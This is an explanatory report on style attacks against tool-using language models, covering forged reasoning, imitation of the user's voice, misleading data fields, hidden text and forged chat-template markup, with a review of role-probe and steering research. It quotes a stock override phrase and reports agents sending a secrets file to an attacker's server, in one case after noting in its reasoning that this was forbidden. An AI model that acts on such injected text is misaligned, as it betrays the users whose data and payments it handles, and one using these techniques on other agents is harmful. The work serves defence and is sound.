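# Style Attacks on Tool-Using Language Models: How Phrasing and Formatting Steer Tool Calls

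## What a style attack on a tool-using model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers can connect a model to tools such as a web browser, an email account, or a payment service. The model can then take real actions by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that software carries out. For example, the model writes out a booking, and software pays for the ticket. A language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads what they return is called an agent.

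A style attack is an attempt by a stranger to get an agent to do something through the phrasing or layout of text it reads. The text may be in a web page, an email or a shared file, and sometimes in the description of a tool. The attacker may, for instance, imitate the voice of the agent's user or present a sales pitch as neutral data. The text need not contain an order, unlike the blunter attacks that made the subject known, where a web page carries a line such as "ignore previous instructions".

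### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare Friday-morning trains between two cities and book one. The 9:15 costs €38. A rival operator runs the 9:40, which costs €62 and takes just as long. The rival wants to sell a seat and controls the text of its own web page.

Before the agent does anything, the software around the model assembles the model's input. OpenAI documents one layout for this input, the harmony format, for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. The input opens with a system message that gives basics such as the date and how much reasoning the model should do. A developer message follows, with the application developer's instructions and each tool's name, purpose and required details. The user's request comes next. The train agent might have one tool that searches timetables, another that opens web pages and a third that books.

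The model continues this text with some reasoning, then a tool call that names a tool and fills in the details, then a marker at which the software stops it. The software runs the tool, appends the result (the tool output) as a new message, and feeds the whole text back to the model, which continues from there. The cycle repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. In the train case, that could mean one search, a visit to each operator's page, and a booking call with a train number. Some calls are hard or impossible to reverse, as OpenAI (2025) warns in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Booking a non-refundable ticket would be one such call.

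These pieces reach the model as one stream of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model processes text. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts this with a person, who can tell a private thought from somebody else's speech because the two arrive by different routes. Under the harmony format, developers should drop the model's old reasoning once it has given a final answer, but keep it while tool calls are under way. So when the operator's page arrives, the model's real notes on the task are a little earlier in the same stream, which matters for some of the attacks.

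### Role tags and the ranking they carry

The software inserts role tags into the stream to show whether the text after them comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Outsiders cannot normally write these tags. If a user types a lookalike, the provider's software typically turns it into ordinary characters.

The tags also carry a ranking. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, call it the instruction hierarchy: a policy, ordered by trust, for settling conflicts between instructions from the system, the developer, the user and tools. The harmony guide puts the system first, then the developer, the user, the model's own messages and, last, tool output. The Model Spec is stricter. There OpenAI gives tool messages no authority whatever, and the same goes for quoted text inside other messages. A model should ignore instructions in such text unless a higher-ranking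 instruction delegates authority to it. (OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026; the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions nothing about the ranking.)

In principle, then, the operator's page has no authority to give the agent orders. But the user asked the agent to read that page and act on it, so the price and departure time listed there should affect the booking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the research paper behind their essay, say the model is meant to incorporate tool output and never obey it. That rule is easy to apply to an order but much harder to apply to a claim, because incorporating a false claim can lead to the same booking as obeying an order.

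The model's own reasoning is another vulnerability. The formal ranking places the model's messages below the user's, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model gives its reasoning a kind of blanket trust, because reasoning would be useless if the model had to re-derive every conclusion before acting on it. An outsider who can pass text off as the model's reasoning may therefore gain more than one who impersonates the user.

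Models learn to follow the ranking through training, which doesn't guarantee that they always will. They can fail to follow it when text in a tool message sounds like it came from someone with more authority, a failure that Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

### Indirect prompt injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted for translation could make the model abandon the translation. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in content that the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page found by a search, an email or a code repository, and never prompts the model directly. The victim is the user, who typed nothing harmful and may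 never see the text.

Whether a text is such an attack depends on the user's task and on who wrote the text, so no list of words can define one. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user wanted a summary, but has followed a legitimate request if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. Similarly, a request for confidential details may be fine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. Chang and colleagues therefore classify each injection together with the user's task and the system's rules about whom to trust.

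This is already a problem for any defence that looks only at the incoming text. Style attacks make the problem worse because they tend to resemble what honest people write.

### Three jobs that style can do

A style attack is one whose effect depends on phrasing or formatting. A researcher can test for this by rewriting the injected text so that a human reader would take the same meaning from it, then checking whether the attack still works. If it succeeds far less often, it depended on style. Ye and colleagues ran this test on forged reasoning, which is text that resembles the model's own chain of thought, and most of the attack's success disappeared.

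Style attacks have no settled name. Some papers use the term "role confusion", which is a theory of why certain attacks work. Others use "framing", where the attacker's content takes the form of a statement, or "tool-preference manipulation", where a flattering description gets a tool used more than it deserves. People who defend products use other terms. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), for example, likens the most effective real attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretext. These terms only partly overlap, but all concern attacks that work through wording or presentation.

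An attacker can make a request seem more authoritative by writing it in a voice or format that the model associates with a more trusted source.

An attacker can use style in place of a request. The text asserts a fact, fills in a field or praises an option, and the agent takes the action the attacker wanted while still pursuing its user's goal.

An attacker can also use style to hide text from people. The model receives the text, but it either doesn't appear on the screen or appears in a form that a person cannot read. Attackers can combine this with the other uses of style by hiding an order, a forged thought or a false statement.

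More of these attacks contain a command than the label might suggest. Text that lends authority needs a request to lend it to. In the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, for example, forged reasoning was used to justify a plain command to upload a file of secrets. Hidden text very often contains a command as well. Requests written like ordinary office messages are harder to classify. OpenAI reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads as a friendly follow-up about restructuring documents, with a short list of action items. Partway down, it claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to process employee profiles, and it asks for an employee's name and address to be sent to an outside system. Although the email sounds routine and never tells the model to ignore anything, it requests an action and claims permission for it, so it belongs with the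 attacks that lend authority. Only text that contains no request, open or polite, counts as fully replacing the command.

### One aim in seven forms

In the train example, the operator wants the agent to book the 9:40, and the table lists seven ways the operator could use its page to get that booking. A keyword filter here means a simple rule that searches incoming text for stock phrases from known attacks. The example is invented, and the last two columns are judgements, not measurements, of what would stand out.

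| Form | What the page contains | Job of the style | What a reader would notice | What a keyword filter would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt command | An order to ignore earlier instructions and book the 9:40 | None | An order to a machine, absurdly out of place on a ticket page | The stock phrase about earlier instructions |
| User's voice | A casual line, as if the customer had changed their mind and now wanted the 9:40 | Lends authority | A stray remark, perhaps mistaken for a customer comment | Nothing; the words are everyday ones |
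| Model's own reasoning | A working note that weighs the user's wishes and settles on the 9:40 | Lends authority | An odd note that seems to belong to another document | Nothing, unless its list covers typical reasoning phrases |
| Data field | An entry for "recommended service" with the 9:40 as its value | Replaces the request | An ordinary badge or table entry | Nothing; honest pages have such fields |
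| Statement of fact | A false notice that the 9:15 has sold out | Replaces the request | A plausible notice, which the rival's page would disprove | Nothing |
| Glowing description | Lavish praise of the 9:40 as the traveller's trusted choice | Replaces the request | Advertising | Nothing |
| Hidden text | Any of the above, in a part of the page that the browser does not display | Hides text from people | Nothing | Whatever it would notice in the visible version, if it reads the page's code |

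Human readers and automated filters miss different attacks. A person who looked at the page would find the forged working note bizarre, but a filter tuned to old attacks would let it through. The reverse can happen with hidden text. Chang and colleagues note that an instruction in a page's code comments may escape visual review but remain available to a detector that reads the full code. The data field, the false notice and the praise are hard for both to catch because they look normal. In most real use, nobody looks at the page, because the user has left that to the agent.

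The agent's behaviour also reveals little about the attack, because the user asked for a booking and the agent made one. Chang and colleagues separate attacks that change which actions an agent takes from attacks that change only the content of an action it would have taken anyway, such as the payee in an expected payment. All seven versions of the train attack can be of the second kind. A monitor that checked only which tools the agent called, and in what order, would find the expected search, page visits and booking.

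The glowing description could be ordinary advertising, since companies praise their trains to human customers every day. If the 9:40 really were more comfortable and the user cared about comfort, the praise would be useful information. It starts to look like an attack when the wording moves the agent away from what its user would choose on the same facts, and more so when the operator has tuned the wording on agents for that purpose. Ye and colleagues speculate that an enthusiastic tone on a shopping page might carry over into the model's own attitude and tilt it towards recommending a purchase, and they expect sellers to exploit such effects legally and on a large scale. The lack of a sharp border between persuasion and manipulation is a real weakness of the concept, and it affects measurement too.

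### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For the train page, they might run the agent a hundred times and find that it books the 9:40 in 30 runs, a rate of 30%. If the agent also books the 9:40 in 25 of a hundred runs when the page is neutral, the attack added five percentage points. Subtracting this baseline matters a great deal for attacks that sway a choice, but hardly at all for the theft of a password file, which almost never happens without an attack.

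Comparing rates from different studies is worse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for doing so. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper's examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

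Much depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues take apart, a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older method had a single response to each harmful request. The new one had 392, eight from each of 49 settings of the model, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability

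1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that comes to 98%, even though the attack itself has not changed. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attacks at different values of *K* to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They also took the undisguised requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. The study had reported 31% success for these requests with one response each. With fifty responses each, at a setting that makes the output highly random, at least one succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study's best jailbreak had scored 88%, though under a different judge.

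Both kinds of figure can be useful, as long as the reader doesn't confuse them. A traveller wants to know the chance that a single booking goes wrong, while an attacker whose page receives thousands of visits can succeed even with a low chance per visit.

Studies also differ in what counts as success. Even within one paper, Ye and colleagues use two measures: in chat, whether the model complied with each of 313 harmful requests, and in 100 agent attacks, whether the agent actually uploaded the secret file. An upload is easy to verify. Compliance calls for a judge, often another language model, and judges err. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to observe is

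(share of real successes that the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both actually fail 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

The choice of test cases also affects how safe a model appears. Chang and colleagues ran 40 cases from AgentDojo, a standard set of office-type tasks with planted injections, on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent low-cost model from OpenAI, with no extra defence. None of the attacks succeeded. They then had another model rewrite the cases so that each injection stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition and changed only the content of an action. On the rewritten cases, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded.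 Some of this difference is due to selection, since they chose the model partly because it had resisted all the original attacks. Even so, someone who read only the first result would have thought the model safe against prompt injection.

The sample is also small. Seven successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 32% (95% interval), and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable. The user's wording can also affect the rate. OpenAI reports that the restructuring email worked 50% of the time when the user gave a specific, broad request telling the agent to check every source it could find. A narrower request might have given a different figure.

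The most informative comparisons therefore come from within a single study, where the model, tasks, number of tries and judge stay fixed and only the style of the injected text changes. Even then, one style can outscore another partly because of judging errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that certain jailbreaks provoke confused answers that common judges wrongly score as successes.

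## How models judge who is speaking from the way text is written

Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that a language model assigns text to a role mainly by how the text sounds, and much less by its role tag. According to their theory of role confusion, a command in a web page can hijack an agent because it reads like something a user would write.

An agent's behaviour alone cannot show whether the model misjudged who was speaking. Suppose an agent follows an instruction on a web page to upload a secret file. The model may have processed the instruction as if it came from the user, or it may have correctly represented the instruction as tool output and complied anyway. In earlier studies, moving instructions from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged, which fits either explanation. Ye and colleagues therefore looked for a way to measure roles inside the model.

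### How a role probe works

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. The activation depends on the token and everything before it, so the word "book" has different activations in a request for a train ticket and in a library catalogue. A role probe is a simple classifier that uses a token's activation to estimate which role the model has assigned to that token.

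Real conversations are poor training data for such a classifier because the style of the text always matches its tags. Text in user tags looks like questions or requests, and text in reasoning tags looks like working notes. A classifier trained on these conversations could learn to use either the style or the tags, and it would be unclear which it had learned.

Ye and colleagues instead used text with no role of its own. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each from large collections of web text. They put one copy of every passage in each of five kinds of tags: system, user, reasoning, visible answer (the assistant role) and tool. The copies differ only in their tags, so any consistent difference between their activations must come from the tags. Random filler text kept the probe from relying on a passage's position.

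For a token with activation *h*, the probe gives each role *r* the probability

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

Training sets the weights *w* and offsets *b*, and the sum runs over all roles. The probability for the reasoning role is called the token's "CoTness" (from "chain of thought"), and the probabilities for the other roles are called Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness. A CoTness of 85% means the token has an 85% chance of being inside reasoning tags, judging by its activation. Most published scores come from a model's middle layers and exclude the tag tokens.

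The probe's probabilities always add up to 100%, and it has no option for text without a role. A high score is therefore meaningful only if the probe works on text unlike its training data. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it could identify roles in both real conversations and unseen web text.

### Tests with missing and wrong tags

One such conversation was a short exchange with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the visible answers. When Ye and colleagues removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and 2% for Userness.

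The second result is surprising because the probe had learned to detect the effect of tags, and the tags had been removed. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style shift the activations in the same direction, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

They repeated the test with 200 conversations on each of four models. This time the wrong tags were tool tags, as in an indirect prompt injection.

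| Model | Userness of user-style text in user tags | Userness of the same text in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88% inside tool tags, whereas it would have been close to zero if tags determined who the model judged to be speaking. Tags had even less effect on text in the style of the model's own answers, which kept 85% to 98% Assistantness inside tool tags. The pattern held through most of each model's layers.

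Position similarly affects how strongly a model treats text as coming from the system. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% for Systemness, and the score fell as the text went on. A correctly tagged system prompt inserted 100 tokens into the input scored only about 5%. Ye and colleagues also gave the model 160 prompts in which the system's instruction conflicted with the user's. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the number of tokens or the overall size of the activations reached 0.60 at most.

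In the models tested, the signal that separates tags on neutral text follows style when style and tag disagree. This is a weaker result than the claim by Ye and colleagues that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. The tags did lower Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, and the probe may underestimate their effect. Web text seldom sounds like a model's working notes, so training on it did not force the probe to ignore that style. The tag could leave another trace in the activations to which the probe gives little weight, and a probe trained on reasoning-style text in the wrong tags might find it. The tests also don't establish what Willison (2026) took them to confirm on his blog, that models cannot tell their own privileged text from untrusted input.

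### Forged reasoning

If style can stand in for a tag, a model should trust text that sounds like its own reasoning as much as it trusts the reasoning itself. Ye and colleagues tested this first in chat, with the 313 harmful requests of StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests, whether these came alone or with a conventional jailbreak. Adding forged reasoning raised compliance to above 80% on both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models, for an average of about 60% across the six. The same attack also worked, without changes, on three models from other developers: GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%).

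The agent experiment is closer to the attacks in this report. The agent could run commands on a computer and had a file of secrets in its workspace. It was asked to fetch a Wikipedia page and summarise it in two or three sentences. Ye and colleagues hid an injection in each of 100 pages, in two versions. The ordinary version contained a command, written as if by a user, to find the secrets and send them to an outside server. The other version added a paragraph of forged reasoning supporting the command.

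The ordinary injections worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. With forged reasoning, the rates were 56% to 70%. With 100 attempts per version, chance can shift such rates by about ten points in either direction, which is far less than the increase.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the records of these runs and counted every attempt to send the file, even if the upload failed. This rule comes from the paper's appendix and is looser than the main text, which refers to completed uploads. In several checks, other judge models reached identical verdicts on all 200 runs, so judging error is less of a concern here than in the chat results.

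In one published transcript, the user had warned the agent not to carry out malicious commands in the page. The agent noted in its own reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then sent the file.

Probe scores from these attacks fit the theory, though more closely for the forged reasoning than for the injected command. The forged reasoning averaged 84% CoTness, as high as real reasoning in the tomato conversation. The command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, a much weaker confusion than in the four-model test. The surrounding text may explain this difference, since the user's messages in the four-model test were part of a dialogue, whereas the injected command was inside an encyclopaedia article.

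### Changing the argument and changing the style

Forged reasoning contains an argument as well as a style, so the chat attack might work because of the argument. Ye and colleagues changed the attack in two ways to test this.

The researchers first kept the style of the forged text but made its argument absurd, justifying the harmful request with an irrelevant fact such as the user's green shirt or lucky coin. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, almost as often as forgeries with plausible arguments (63%).

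Ye and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, with instructions to preserve its content. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a large drop for every model. Across the full set of requests on gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's CoTness score on the probe fell from 79% to 29%, and its Userness score after rewriting was 63%. The original forgeries' CoTness of 79% was higher than the 68% average for the model's real reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspect that forgeries exaggerate the habits of the style they copy.

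Partial rewrites that altered only one aspect of the style gave results in between, with CoTness scores of 75%, 65%, 60% and 42% and success rates of 58%, 42%, 42% and 26%. Replacing one common two-word phrase lowered success by 19 points, though a human reader would hardly notice the change.

This is the best evidence in the paper because Ye and colleagues changed the style themselves instead of only observing that it varied. But the model that did the rewriting also wrote the forgeries, and any other quality it changed, such as how confident the text sounds, would count as style. The rewriting test also took place only in chat. The agent experiment had no version with the style removed, so part of the jump from near zero to 56–70% could come from the added justification itself. The chat results make it unlikely that the justification explains the whole jump, but they come from a different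 task.

### Role scores and attack success

If role confusion drives these attacks, the role score of an injected text should predict whether the attack works. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of 626 forgeries (313 originals and a rewritten version of each) before the model had written anything, then grouped the attempts by score. The success rate rose fairly steadily from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

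Some of that slope was bound to appear. The collection mixes originals, which score high and usually work, with rewrites, which score low and usually fail, so the success rate would rise with any measure that separates the two. A more informative test is whether the score still predicts success among originals alone and among rewrites alone.

A second experiment, which used ordinary injections against gpt-oss-20b, comes closer to answering it. Ye and colleagues kept the command exactly the same and varied only the short template around it, using 212 templates. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the text came from, such as the user or a tool; 42 borrowed message headers from other models' chat formats, which imitate markup more than voice; 67 were small variations in formatting; and 30 were controls without any role signal. They ran 1,000 attempts on pages drawn from ten Wikipedia articles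 and measured Userness on the command alone.

Templates that claimed the text came from the user made up 24% of the collection but all of the top 5% by Userness. Merely stating in the page that the text came from the user thus shifted the model's internal representation of the command towards the user role. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

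Userness also predicted success among templates that claimed the same role. The researchers fitted this model to the attempts, with templates that declared the assistant role as the baseline:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template claims the user) − 0.64 (if it claims a tool)

Userness helps predict success even when the claimed role is held constant. An increase of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 2.4).

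The correlation could still be a by-product of something else. A web page reaches the model as a long mass of code and text, and the model may follow a command more readily if the command stands out from the rest. A template that resembles a chat message could both raise Userness and make the command more conspicuous. The same correlation would then appear even if only conspicuousness made the model more likely to comply.

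Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, give some reason to take that possibility seriously. Working at the security company Operant AI, they compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internals, including an adaptation of the role probes. They tested how well the methods separated 2,000 attacks from 1,000 harmless texts on each of two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B.

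The role probes detected successful attacks better than failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.822 versus 0.631 on Qwen and 0.802 versus 0.757 on Gemma. Injected text that changed the model's response therefore tended to look more like privileged text inside the model, as role confusion predicts. But Attention Tracker detected successful attacks better than the role probes did, with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. It measures how much the model's attention (the mechanism that draws on earlier text to produce the next token) has moved away from the trusted task.

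This is the closest work here to an outside replication, though a loose one. Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness, whereas Ye and colleagues used Userness and CoTness. Gupta and Tembey's attacks also targeted the model's written response rather than real tool calls, and they replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that presented the embedded instruction as authoritative. Such variants made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. This could be expected to widen the gap in Systemness between successful and failed attacks, yet the gap on Gemma was only 0.046.

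### Testing for cause inside the model

Ye and colleagues propose that style changes the role a model assigns to a text, and that the changed role makes the model comply. Their rewriting test shows that style affects both the role score and compliance, but not whether it affects compliance by changing the role. Plain prose might, for instance, also make it easier for the model to recognise a false claim about its rules. Testing whether the role affects compliance requires changing the role inside the model without changing the text.

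Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, ran experiments of this sort on small open models. They wrote prompts in which the same command was either something the user wanted done or part of a note that the user wanted summarised. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave them a role direction:

*d* = (μ_instruction − μ_data) / ‖μ_instruction − μ_data‖

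They could then push an activation along this line, towards "instruction" or towards "data".

Probes trained on the same prompts could tell whether a command was the model's to carry out, even when the usual link between role and quotation marks was reversed, with an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. So these models represent whether a command is theirs to carry out, at least when the user's wording makes it clear. This suggests that they don't rely on style alone, though the prompts did not include cases where style and role tags conflicted.

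In a simple choice between a weather tool and a calculator, Yu and colleagues took the component of the activations along the role direction from one prompt and inserted it into another. In the later layers of Qwen, this switched the chosen tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while changing everything except that component switched it in 4% to 7%. In earlier layers, where the role was already readable, inserting the component never changed the choice.

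On the realistic attacks in AgentDojo, however, pushing activations back along the role direction barely helped, even though the direction separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC as high as 0.835. On Llama's Slack tasks, attack success was 32.5% without the edit, 31.6% with it, and 32.1% with a random direction. A direction estimated from successful and failed attacks on the same kind of task reduced success to 19.5%.

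This counts against a simple reading of role confusion, but it doesn't refute the theory. The direction that Yu and colleagues used separates commands the user wants followed from commands the user only quotes, rather than text in user tags from text in tool tags. Steering along a single direction may also be too crude to correct how a model represents a long tool output.

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) looked for internal directions that would stop a model from following injections. He found that the role signal was causally tied to following injections in one model but not in another. His final edit for gpt-oss-20b, the model Ye and colleagues used for most of their detailed work, included a small share of a user-versus-tool direction taken from role probes. His edit for Qwen3-30B did not include it. Two other directions separated attacks cleanly but failed to change behaviour when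 he altered them, and he concludes that directions that correlate with attacks are common but directions that change behaviour are not.

Models also appear to comply with some attacks they have noticed. Gupta and Tembey describe a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, which covered 634 steps at which a probe had detected that the model was reading an injection. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Its representation of the text's source could still have been wrong. But the warnings in its reasoning suggest that some failures happen after it has registered the danger, which role confusion alone doesn't explain.

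### Attribution graphs

Researchers must choose in advance what a role probe will detect. An attribution graph instead works backwards from the model's output to estimate which internal features (patterns that respond to things such as a word, a topic or a piece of formatting) contributed to it. Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* applies this method to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. In the test prompts, a user asks for something like a product review, and the tool returns text containing a command to call a different tool.

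In one partly successful attack, the graph led back to the marker at the start of the model's earlier, legitimate tool call. The attack may have worked partly because the model was repeating a pattern, with one tool call making another likely, which was the researchers' first idea. Repetition could not be the whole cause, because all 544 of their prompts had that earlier call and many of the attacks failed.

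The format of the tool's output also affected how often attacks worked. They succeeded more often when the tool returned a single field of text than when other data surrounded the injected field. With one web-browsing tool, the model made no call after a separate title was added to the result, even though the injected command was unchanged. A feature that promotes the word "I", which often starts a refusal or a question to the user, became strongly active, and suppressing it restored the malicious call.

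The original prompt placed the tool's result inside the model's own turn. When the researchers moved the result into a separate message with its own role, average attack success fell sharply for every tool. This is evidence against the idea that tags hardly matter. It can also support role confusion, since the original layout presented third-party text as part of the model's own output and the new one did not. Because the tags and layout changed together, the result does not show how much the tags contributed.

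The graphs give limited support to any explanation. Many of the most influential features had no clear meaning, and the researchers often couldn't trace them back to the text that activated them. Turning up two features linked to the word "email" lowered the probability of a tool call from 76% to 38%, but turning them down also lowered it, to 46%, which should not happen if the features had a simple role in the decision. Zenity Labs also warns against generalising. Naming the tool in the injected text helped attacks on this model, but the company's testers had seen it make a leading commercial model more likely to treat the text as suspicious.

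### Which models and attacks the theory covers

The probe results come from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probes require access to a model's activations, so only the developer can run them on a closed model. Linear probes also assume that a model stores roles along straight directions. Ye and colleagues found that this was true of the user and assistant roles in every model they tried, but less often of reasoning. They note that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well. The tomato conversation, the CoTness measurements and all 1,000 template trials used that model, so the results on forged reasoning may be clearer than they would be in other models.

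The attack worked on models from 2025, but by June 2026 Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models mostly resist it. They doubt that these models have learned to tell roles apart. They think the models have learned to discount text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, which is closer to memorising an attack pattern than to reading the role tag. A model that can't distinguish its real reasoning from a forgery must also rely less on its real reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful. This argument is plausible, but it remains a guess without probe results from the closed models, because a model would refuse whether it had learned to perceive roles or only to discount unfamiliar text.

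Better role perception would not stop every style attack either. Schneier (2026) recommended the work on his security blog in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, and a commenter, Clive Robinson, objected that people have never perceived roles infallibly and that fraud flourishes as a result. He advised treating prompt injection like social engineering, by limiting it and checking for it, because it cannot be eliminated.

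Some attacks work without confusing the model about roles. Russinovich also studied attacks that change only a detail of a tool call the agent was going to make anyway. His probes could detect the outcome only in the activations as the model wrote the detail into the call, not in those on the retrieved text. The false sold-out notice in the train example could also mislead an agent that correctly treated the whole page as tool output.

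## Text that imitates chat markup and structured data

An attacker who can copy a trusted voice can also copy the markup that normally surrounds it. Text in a web page might seem to end the tool's message and begin a new one from the user, and text in one field of a database record might seem to close that record and open another.

### Chat templates and special tokens

A chat template turns a conversation into the single stream of tokens a model processes. OpenAI's harmony format is one, and the Qwen, Llama and GLM families of open models have their own. The template adds special tokens to mark where each message starts and ends, and includes the name of the message's role. Each special token has its own entry in the model's vocabulary and its own vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training and uses wherever the token appears.

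If a stranger types the characters of such a marker into a web page, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may convert them into the special token itself. The model then cannot distinguish the forgery from a real marker. The tokenizer may instead split the characters into ordinary tokens that spell out the marker. The text looks the same to a person in both cases. Providers who sanitise their input ensure that the characters become ordinary tokens.

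Sanitising is less common than it should be. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM, a popular program for running open models, and found that it turned marker text inside tool output into real special tokens. The usual remedy is a tokenizer option from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but it covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. For 255 of Hugging Face's 400 most-downloaded chat models, the option does not cover markers for tool calls or tool output.

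When input is sanitised, a model only has to find the most recent real special token and read the role name next to it to identify who is speaking. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a network of just two layers could do this. But training doesn't force a model to learn this rule, because the writing style, visible layout and special tokens all agree in ordinary conversations, and a model that relies on any of them will get the right answer. An imitation of the layout in ordinary characters can fool a model that learned to rely on it.

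### ChatInject

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, ICLR 2026) measured how much forged markup adds to an injection's effectiveness. The tests used 389 cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. AgentDojo runs complete tasks and checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. InjecAgent checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's instruction after reading one poisoned tool output.

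The basic attack was an overt command in plain text. Another version wrapped the same words in the target model's own chat template, so that the override line seemed to come from the system and the command from the user. The multi-turn attack was a fabricated seven-turn conversation in which a user explains why they need something done and the assistant agrees to do it alongside the original task. This conversation also came in two versions, one as a plain transcript and one in the model's template.

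The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo for the six open models. The averages for the two conversation columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Plain command | Command in forged template | Plain conversation | Conversation in forged template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
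| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| Average | 5.2% | 32.1% | 20.0% | 39.0% |

On InjecAgent, using a forged template raised the average success rate from 15.1% to 45.9% for the command and from 7.7% to 52.3% for the conversation. The command succeeded more often in the template on every model and both benchmarks, though the gain for Grok-2 on InjecAgent was only about one point. Because the words of the command stayed the same, this is good evidence that the markup itself matters.

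Adding the fabricated conversation helped less reliably. It raised the average for forged templates by only six or seven points, and it weakened the attack on Kimi-K2 in both benchmarks. When written as a plain transcript, it did worse than the simple command on InjecAgent.

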